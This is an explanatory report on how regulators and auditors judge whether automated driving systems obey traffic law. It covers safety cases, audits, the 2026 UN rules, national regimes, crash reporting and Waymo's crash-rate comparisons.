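Accounts differ on how much access the experts had. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* reports that the regulator's expert did not have full access to the system, while SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* reports that the experts had confidential access to the algorithm. Both may be right. The Federal Court of Australia asked the experts to explain the algorithm with reference to source code and written descriptions, so they had at least some of the code. But according to the blog post *Trivago fined for bias pricing* (2020), Trivago did not disclose how much weight the algorithm gave each factor and called no employees to explain how it worked.

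SCL explains that the judge relied mainly on the results of test queries, not on a detailed analysis of the algorithm. In 66.8% of listings, the site's top offer was not the cheapest.

The Trivago case is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a driving system, because confidentiality rules protected the company's secrets and outside testing provided the key evidence. But driving systems are harder to judge. Anyone could check Trivago's simple promise about prices against the offers on the screen, whereas deciding whether a car drove with due care takes judgement. Trivago's failures were also so common that a sample of a hundred listings would have revealed them. If a car illegally passes one stopped school bus in a thousand, testers could easily watch hundreds of encounters without seeing a violation.

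The court also had to judge a pattern across many listings, while a trial after a crash usually concerns one decision. Even a reliable failure rate would not establish why the car failed in that crash. To find out why, an investigator would have to rerun the decision with the original sensor data and the original software, which the developer may have replaced several times since.

Route Fifty expects such cases to be expensive and to need close collaboration between lawyers and technical experts. It suggests that regulators require companies to document their systems adequately in advance. For driving systems, that should include keeping an exact copy of every released version, because nobody can rerun the decision that led to a crash without the version that made it.

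## Safety cases, audits and type approval

Approval authorities already require developers to document their systems before the cars go on sale, and much of an assessor's work is checking those documents. The most important is the safety case, the developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. The assessor also audits the developer's safety management system, the organisation and processes it uses to find, assess and control risks over a product's life. Finally, the assessor tests whether the car behaves as the documents describe.

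### A safety case for stop signals

A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Suppose a developer claims that its ADS illegally passes fewer than 1 in 100,000 stop signals within its operational design domain, the places and conditions the developer designed the system for. The table uses invented figures to show one way to support this claim, and lists the questions an auditor might ask first.

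| Smaller claim | Developer's evidence | Auditor's questions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every kind of stop signal the car will meet | A lawyer's review of the traffic code | Does the list include temporary lights and police officers' hand signals? |
| The car recognises these signals in time to stop | 600,000 recorded signals, none missed | Who chose the recordings, and do they include snow and low sun? |
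| The car stops for the signals it recognises | 600,000 simulated approaches and 500 on a track, no violations | Did any test give the car a reason to keep going, such as a lorry close behind? |
| The company will notice violations in service | A fleet log with no violations | How does the log establish that a signal was there? |
| The evidence applies to the cars on the road | A list of software versions | Which tests did the developer repeat after the last update? |

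By the 3/*n* rule, each set of 600,000 rules out failure rates above 1 in 200,000, so the two kinds of failure together should stay below 1 in 100,000. An auditor who accepts this arithmetic can still defeat the claim by finding a signal missing from the list. If police officers give 1 in 20,000 stop signals and the car ignores half of those, it illegally passes 1 in 40,000 signals for this reason alone, two and a half times the claimed limit. The auditor would have good grounds for raising this, because under draft guidance on new UN rules, as summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an ADS should have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents".

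The fleet log is weak evidence of compliance if the car's own perception determines what goes into it. Suppose the cars meet a million red lights but fail to recognise 100 and drive through them. The log will show 999,900 red lights and no violations. The auditor should ask for a count from another source, such as the city's records of when each light was red.

With an end-to-end system, the auditor can also challenge how the developer has divided the argument. Separate claims about recognising a signal and stopping for it make sense only if the car stops because it recognised the signal, so the developer would have to show that changing the light changes the car's path. The developer could instead drop the division and test the complete system on 300,000 representative approaches to signals.

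The people who write a safety case usually believe that their product is safe, which can affect what they look for. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed it was safe anyway. Auditors should therefore spend most of their time looking for ways the main claim could be false.

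### Auditing the company and testing the car

A safety case describes a system at one moment, while an audit of the safety management system checks whether the company would notice and correct a fault that appeared later. The auditor can pick ten traffic violations from the engineers' fault reports and find out who judged how serious each one was, how long the correction took, whether anyone tested the correction, and whether the safety case changed. The auditor can also pick a software release and ask who had the power to stop it, and whether that person has ever stopped a release.

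An audit is much less useful if the auditor only checks that documents exist, because a company can have a training plan and still employ engineers who don't know the traffic code of the city where its cars drive. Two July 2026 proposals for the UN guidance, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would shift it towards this kind of check. One would delete the expectation that a company actively develop and maintain its staff's competence through structured training, and refer instead to the existence and maintenance of training plans. The other would replace "effective communication channels" with a reference to the existence of such channels. Auditors may still look further, and the second proposal's stated aim was to streamline the text.

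Confirmatory tests are too few to establish a low violation rate. Fifty clean approaches to a stop signal rule out only rates above about 6%. But if a developer claims a rate below 1 in 100,000, a single violation in fifty ordinary approaches should make the assessor doubt it, because the chance of seeing one would be below 1 in 2,000 if the claim were true. The assessor should also doubt any other claim that rests on the same simulator or recordings. It makes sense to concentrate the tests where the safety case looks weakest, for example on temporary lights.

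### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places with type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

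Members of the second treaty do not have to adopt the template. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so explains why to the World Forum in writing.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of them object. Approvals under it can therefore begin no earlier than the end of January 2027.

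Both versions cover every ADS, including those that may prompt a person to take over, but not supervised assistance such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a safety case, and results from tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Authorities review these and may also require audits, demonstrations or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR.

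An ADS has to comply with traffic law, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this "through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials", according to the UN's vehicle standards body (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). Sidley points out that the draft GTR sets no single performance metric. A manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend its own limit on violations, such as the 1 in 100,000 in the example above.

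Some of the duties are open to interpretation. For instance, an ADS must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, but almost any manoeuvre can make another driver slow down. The British government proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to make clear that joining a road from a slip road or waiting at a turn does not break this rule.

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, including any differences between countries, and no method would be presumed better than another. One manufacturer might compare its car with a model of a reference driver, and another with a description of good driving behaviour.

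The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated driving system (ADS) meets the standard. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the ADS hits the pedestrian because it needs 25 m to stop. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 22.5 m, so the ADS fails the standard. A reference driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in one second needs 26 m and also hits the pedestrian, so the same ADS meets the standard. An assessor should ask for the result under several reasonable reference drivers.

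This benchmark also concerns safety, so meeting it is no substitute for evidence that the car obeys the law.

Every vehicle must store safety-relevant data about its automated driving. A guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so investigators would not depend on the manufacturer's equipment. Activation and deactivation times show whether the software or a person was driving. To find out whether a light was red, an investigator would also need camera recordings, so the approval authority should ask how long the manufacturer keeps them.

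Manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale and report safety problems to the authorities. A guidance proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes a reportable performance issue as one that affects the system's ability to drive and either presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variability. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction puts nobody in immediate danger, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not report this. The guidance would be more useful for checking lawfulness if it required manufacturers to report traffic violations regardless of risk.

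Measures of danger cannot fill this gap. European Commission research, presented to the UN working group in October, tested such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it would miss a car running a red light with nobody ahead, because there is no following distance to measure.

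The guidance document is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum is due to vote on it in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 may take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants could submit safety cases before the authorities have agreed on how to interpret the rules.

### Judgement or pass marks?

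The new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them explained this to the World Forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

This choice makes sense because a fixed test covers few situations, and developers can tune their software to it. A safety case can cover any situation the developer or assessor thinks of, and a management system remains in place after the tests. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, published in EUR-Lex, supplements tests of these systems with documentation, citing their complexity. Rules about arguments and processes also apply equally to modular and end-to-end designs. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads work on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed this technology-neutral approach in the University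 of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

The main drawback of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes the argument, chooses the benchmark and selects most of the evidence. Two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, and nobody can compare two manufacturers that set themselves different limits. An authority also finds it harder to refuse approval when it can't point to a failed test.

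One requirement for automated driving systems calls for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response, which is what happens when the system can't continue driving normally. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of this word that removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and number of tests. This allows for differences between systems, but an assessor who thinks 30 tests are too few would have no agreed method to cite.

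China has a more prescriptive method for testing compliance with traffic law. A research institute under its Ministry of Public Security divided driving into 12 core tasks and wrote 398 criteria to check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) reports that China was already using the results to evaluate cars in a pilot project. A fixed list makes cars easier to compare, but it may omit something important, and meeting all 398 criteria once is little evidence of how often a car would fail any of them.

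The two approaches can work together. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods an authority has already agreed to accept. A manufacturer may use a different method if it demonstrates equivalent safety or compliance, which the authority assesses case by case. Authorities could publish such a method for measurable traffic rules, with a required number of encounters and a maximum violation rate for each rule. A car that repeatedly ran stop signs would then fail, however persuasive its safety case. For rare situations and open-textured duties, the safety case would remain the main evidence.

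### Gaps that governments have found

Governments began listing faults in the new rules within months of adopting them. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on mismatches between the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 and the assessment provisions in section 8. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. The first kind of gap is more serious, because it leaves a manufacturer with a duty that no one has clear instructions to check. The United Kingdom asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it.

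Until governments decide, an authority can protect itself by making its own table, with a row for each requirement and columns for the evidence, the person who checked it and the result. An empty row would show that nobody had assessed that requirement.

In an October paper, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems. It acknowledged benefits such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, but warned that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.

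Special requirements for end-to-end systems would fit awkwardly with the working group's mandate, which calls for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals. They would also require a definition of "end-to-end", a term developers already use for very different designs. A better solution would be to state what every developer must be able to do. For example, the rules could require every manufacturer to rerun a recorded decision on the original software and show that the result matches what the car did. A modular system would probably meet this requirement easily, while the developer of an end-to-end system might have to store more data.

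Changes of this kind will take time. The group responsible for the next phase was due to hold its first official meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it has until January 2029 to draft proposals. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

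### European, British and American rules

The EU has a type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. It combines tests with a safety management system and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. The European Commission (2025) explains in an interpretation document how manufacturers can provide evidence of compliance.

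Traffic law differs between member states, so an EU-wide approval cannot establish that a car drives lawfully everywhere. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a draft, had the manufacturer list the member states and areas for which it had assessed compliance with local traffic rules. Such a list is valuable because it shows where compliance has not been assessed. For example, a car assessed against German rules may never have encountered an Italian restricted-traffic zone. Member states also keep the right to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, according to a recital on EUR-Lex.

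Supervised systems fall under different rules. Under the UN rules on driver assistance, manoeuvres that the system initiates should follow national traffic rules, but the UN rules allow for the possibility that full compliance may be unachievable and that the driver will compensate. An assessor of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) therefore assesses the driver and the software together. Tesla also applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules do not allow and requires a level of safety at least equivalent to the ordinary requirements. The Dutch authority's 18-month assessment could therefore end in approval without establishing that the software would obey traffic law without supervision.

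Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets safety and legality as separate requirements for a self-driving vehicle, which must be able to meet both without human control or monitoring. A vehicle travels "legally" under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

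Of these laws' definitions, the British one is closest to a violation rate, and it does not require proof of zero risk, which would be impossible. But the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk or a method for measuring it. A single average over all traffic rules would be a poor measure. A car that obeyed a million speed limits and drove past all ten stopped school buses it met would have an average violation rate of about 1 in 100,000. Assessors would need a separate limit for each important rule.

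*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US federal standards to which manufacturers self-certify do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. NHTSA supplements these standards with voluntary guidance, which it began revising on 31 July 2026, and it is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The new version may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions, but a company could ignore them without breaking a federal rule.

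State requirements vary widely. Ahsan and colleagues reviewed ten jurisdictions and found that Georgia and North Carolina let companies operate once they register and insure their vehicles and certify that the vehicles comply with federal standards and state traffic law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, certification through an official channel, and reports after deployment. California, Texas, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia require a permit or other authorisation before companies can operate.

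A company can get a permit without a close examination of how its cars drive. Texas introduced its permit requirement in September 2025 with a fairly short list of conditions, such as a recording device on the vehicle. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a company that carries passengers needs permission from two agencies. In Georgia, a company only has to state that its cars obey the law before putting them on the road, and any independent check of that statement comes afterwards.

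### Who audits, and who pays

The manufacturer normally pays for its own assessment, whether a public authority or a private technical service carries it out. Tesla's objection to the Dutch authority's €365,000 bill shows that an authority may have to defend the cost of a thorough assessment. A private firm may also lose future work if it is strict, because the manufacturer can hire another auditor next time. In Europe, manufacturers can choose which national authority to approach, and other countries generally have to recognise its approval under the ordinary procedure.

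A manufacturer can pay for the assessment without controlling it. The authority could charge a fixed fee before work starts, choose the audit firm itself and change the firm every few years. It could also publish a summary of each assessment with the main claims, violation limits and open questions, since there is little basis for treating a claimed violation rate as a trade secret.

An independent assessor is of little use without expertise. Judging the stop-signal case requires someone who knows local traffic law, a statistician, and an engineer who understands how the developer trained the model. Few authorities are likely to employ all three. At the January 2026 meeting on the draft Regulation No. 185, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on authorities' competence also apply to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. The British representative answered that they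 apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country may therefore have to admit cars that its own authority lacks the staff to assess.

Dividing the work among several authorities can also leave gaps. A proposal before the UN working party would require the authority that approves a vehicle to also certify the manufacturer's management systems. Three industry associations objected in September that this would lead to double or triple approvals of the same management system. They would let authorities agree among themselves on the use of certificates. Their concern about duplicated work is reasonable, but an authority that accepts another's certificate should at least receive the full audit report. Otherwise it can't check whether the processes described in the safety case exist.

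Similar gaps can arise between companies when a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier, as Mercedes-Benz plans to do with Wayve. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered whether an authority could approve the ADS separately from the car. This would allow independent audits of the supplier and avoid repeating the assessment for every model. But they warn in their paper that companies may withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If a car stops too late for a red light, the supplier may blame the brakes and the carmaker may blame the software. The approval should therefore name one company that is responsible for how the complete car behaves.

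### When an update voids the evidence

Even a thorough assessment can go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing the software. Ahsan and colleagues note that updates alter a system's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. In Pennsylvania, an approval lasts indefinitely unless there is a material change, so whether it survives an update depends on who decides what is material.

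UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers in type-approval countries to have a management system for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer itself assesses whether the change could affect anything the authority approved, and if it could, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. For a retrained end-to-end model, the manufacturer has to test the new version before it can make this assessment.

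In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a further management system specifically for AI, covering training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring on the road. The proposal aims to regulate AI through a company's processes instead of product-specific AI tests or re-approval of model updates. This would let manufacturers correct faults quickly, which matters when a fleet is already breaking a rule. But a company can follow a careful process and still release a model that has become worse at stopping for school buses, so auditors should also see test results for each new model.

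In the stop-signal case, some of the evidence remains valid after the model is retrained. The list of signals still holds, although a new law or a new city could make it incomplete. The developer can rerun the recordings and simulated approaches, but it should regularly replace some of them so that the model isn't gradually tuned to them. Track tests are slower, so repeating only a sample is a reasonable compromise. The fleet log has to start from zero because the old entries describe the behaviour of a different model.

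A safety case could state in advance which changes would void each piece of evidence and what the developer would then do. The authority would approve these conditions along with the car. For small changes, the developer would rerun the tests and send in the results. For a new model, it would also need permission before general release.

The developer could rebuild the fleet evidence by releasing the new model to a few cars first. If 100 cars in a fleet of 10,000 received it and each met 200 stop signals a day, they would meet 300,000 signals in 15 days. If an independent check found no violations, that would be enough to rule out violation rates above 1 in 100,000. Rules that seldom apply would take far longer to check this way, and the public would share the road with the new model in the meantime. The method works only if the records from those cars are complete and someone other than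 the developer can verify them.

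## Records from fleets in service

A fleet carrying passengers has thousands of encounters every day, so nobody has to stage them. But an assessor learns about an encounter only if somebody records it. Regulators get most of their information from crash reports that companies must file, notices that police officers write, statistics that companies choose to publish, and complaints and videos from the public.

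### Mandatory crash reports

The main American source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report crashes since 2021. The current version, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), names 106 manufacturers and operators. They must report certain crashes on public roads if an ADS or a supervised system was engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before.

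A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD. If a supervised car hits a wall and needs towing, the company doesn't have to report it unless someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag opens.

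The duty to report begins when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. It also covers crashes in which the automated car did not hit anything but allegedly contributed, for example by braking so sharply that two other cars collided. These broad definitions make it hard for a company to argue that a serious crash was not reportable.

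The order does not cover near misses, and companies do not have to report their mileage. NHTSA considered requiring both but decided this would add too much work or change the purpose of the order, which it calls an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. It also declined to require independent verification and instead compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to see whether companies are leaving crashes out. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

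A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how the order can lead to an investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Waymo told the agency on the day of the crash and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation the day it received that report, to examine whether the car had been cautious enough, including whether it had kept to the speed limit. If the car had stopped just short of the child, Waymo would not have had to report the incident, even if the car had been speeding.

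### Notices from the police

Police officers can record violations that harm nobody. California approved new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these vehicles. Since 1 July, an officer who sees an alleged traffic violation by an automated car may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer.

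According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who issues a notice of noncompliance leaves it with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene or sends it to the company. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it as a priority because the driving looked dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

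These notices depend on an officer being present, noticing the violation and deciding to act. Suppose officers see one in 1,000 of a fleet's violations and write a notice for half of those. Five notices would correspond to about 10,000 violations. If the city doubled its patrols, the number of notices would rise even if the cars drove no differently. The DMV also depends on the accused company to send it each notice. Police departments could send the DMV their own lists of notices so that it could check whether any are missing.

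A count of violations means little without the number of encounters, and parking tickets are an example. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to about 21 a day in 2026. The cars may have become worse at parking, or they may have stopped more often as the service grew. The city would need to know how many times they stopped to tell which.

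### Complaints and other people's cameras

Members of the public report incidents that companies have no duty to report. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority cited a series of emergency calls about automated cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. Some of the stops lasted hours. According to a California State Assembly paper that describes the calls, the reported incidents were probably only a fraction of the total.

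Video is often better evidence than a caller's description. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video from November 2026 in which a Waymo car tries to get around highway patrol cars on a San Francisco freeway. Such a recording can prove that a car did something, but not how often it does so, because people rarely share videos of robotaxis that stop correctly. The viewer also can't tell which software version was driving or what the car had detected.

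A regulator can still act on a few events if they are dangerous enough. On 17 November, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said the ban followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The DMV could not have seen this problem in Waymo's published crash rates, which cover only surface streets.

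### How driverless and human crash rates compare

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with police-reported crashes in the same counties. It weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also allows for the estimated 32% that human drivers don't report to the police.

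The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents left 736 crashes from all companies. Many were too minor to have appeared in police records if a human had been driving, so the researchers read each description and kept the 159 crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

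| Source | Type of crash | Driverless cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
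| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo's results are approximations calculated from its published figures, and they treat the human rates as exact. The top row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

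The size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is not adjusted for unreported crashes. The two sources also define injury crashes slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below the first benchmark and about 47% below the second. Waymo does better than human drivers on either benchmark, but an assessor who quotes a percentage should say where the human rate came from.

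Other companies do not publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore compared the kinds of crash rather than their frequency, using 2,450 federal reports from all operators. For the years with human data, crashes involving a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

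### Criticism of the crash data

The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and their wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions. In 26 cases, the damage records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore relied on the damage records for the rear-end result.

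Companies also fill in the same form differently. For a car without a driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "remote". A researcher who selected only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and could easily mistake the results for those of the whole industry.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better because crashes involving them have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim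 that empty cars explain the whole benefit.

Another objection, made in the title of Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that human drivers set too low a standard for safety. Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a more demanding benchmark. Waymo uses this benchmark in its tests of collision avoidance, but says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

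The IIHS also doubts that its method can keep up with growing fleets, because people have to read every description. Its president, David Harkey, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and NHTSA to record crashes in the same categories as its other databases.

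### Fewer crashes and more violations

Even better crash data would not show whether a fleet obeys the law. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying of Waymo's cars that "to our knowledge, they don't speed". The IIHS study could not test this, because it counted crashes and had no record of how fast the cars drove the rest of the time.

Most violations cause no crash, so a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still break a particular rule more often. The fleet of 10,000 robotaxis in the earlier example covers 100 million miles in 50 days and meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day. Suppose it has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but illegally passes 2% of stopped buses, while human drivers illegally pass 1%, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child.

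| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes of all kinds | 400 | 80 |
| Stopped school buses met | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Illegal passes | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expected injuries from illegal passes | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The robotaxis break the rule twice as often, but an assessor would almost certainly not learn this from the crash reports. The fleet would have to drive a billion miles before the assessor could expect one injury from an illegal pass, and by then it would have passed 10,000 buses illegally.

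Counting encounters would reveal the problem much sooner. A reviewer who checked one day's recordings of every stopped bus would expect to find 20 violations. At the human rate, 20 or more would occur on only about one such day in 300.

### Human practice or the law as written

Human violation rates per encounter are hard to find. Counts of cars illegally passing school buses usually come from bus drivers or from cameras on the buses, and they often don't include how many cars stopped. Two illegal passes in a day could mean that 1% of 200 drivers broke the law, or 10% of 20.

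The recordings of German motorways come closer to a baseline, but they give the share of vehicles that broke each rule over a period of a few seconds. An assessor therefore cannot compare them directly with a robotaxi's record over a whole day.

Even with good human data, an assessor would have to decide whether to judge a fleet by it. Suppose human drivers illegally pass 1% of stopped school buses and a fleet passes 0.5%. The argument for judging the fleet by human practice is that each trip it takes over from a human driver halves the risk of a violation. If a regulator kept the fleet off the road until it never broke the rule, more children would encounter drivers who break it twice as often. Strict obedience can also cause problems, as the German transport ministry argued when it accepted driving slightly over the speed limit.

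But a human driver who illegally passes a school bus can't escape a fine by showing that other drivers do it more often. Human violations come from the separate decisions of many people, while a fleet's violations may come from one fault that the company can correct in every car. And if common behaviour set the standard, an automated car could speed wherever most drivers do.

The law as written is therefore the better standard for deciding whether a car committed a violation. Human violation rates are useful for deciding how urgent the problem is and whether to restrict the fleet while the company corrects it. They can also reveal a badly formalised rule. If most careful drivers fail a check, a regulator should review the check before using it against a developer.

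### Safety performance indicators

Regulators and developers also want warnings before a crash. A safety performance indicator is a measurement a developer tracks while its cars are in service. The European Commission's October 2026 presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour.

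The Commission's analysis of recorded crashes and near-crashes tested two kinds of leading indicator, distance headway and time to collision. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds.

Time to collision had an area under the curve of 0.832, compared with 0.883 for distance headway. This is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Both scores are good, but they do not make a single warning reliable. An indicator with a score of about 0.88 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 ended in a crash, there would be about 20,000 false alarms for each crash.

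Such an indicator is more useful for following trends. If the share of flagged stretches rose from 20% to 25% after a software update, the developer would have good reason to investigate before anyone was hurt. However, the recordings came from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. Jang's results show that automated cars have a different mix of crashes, so developers should check that the indicators also predict those crashes.

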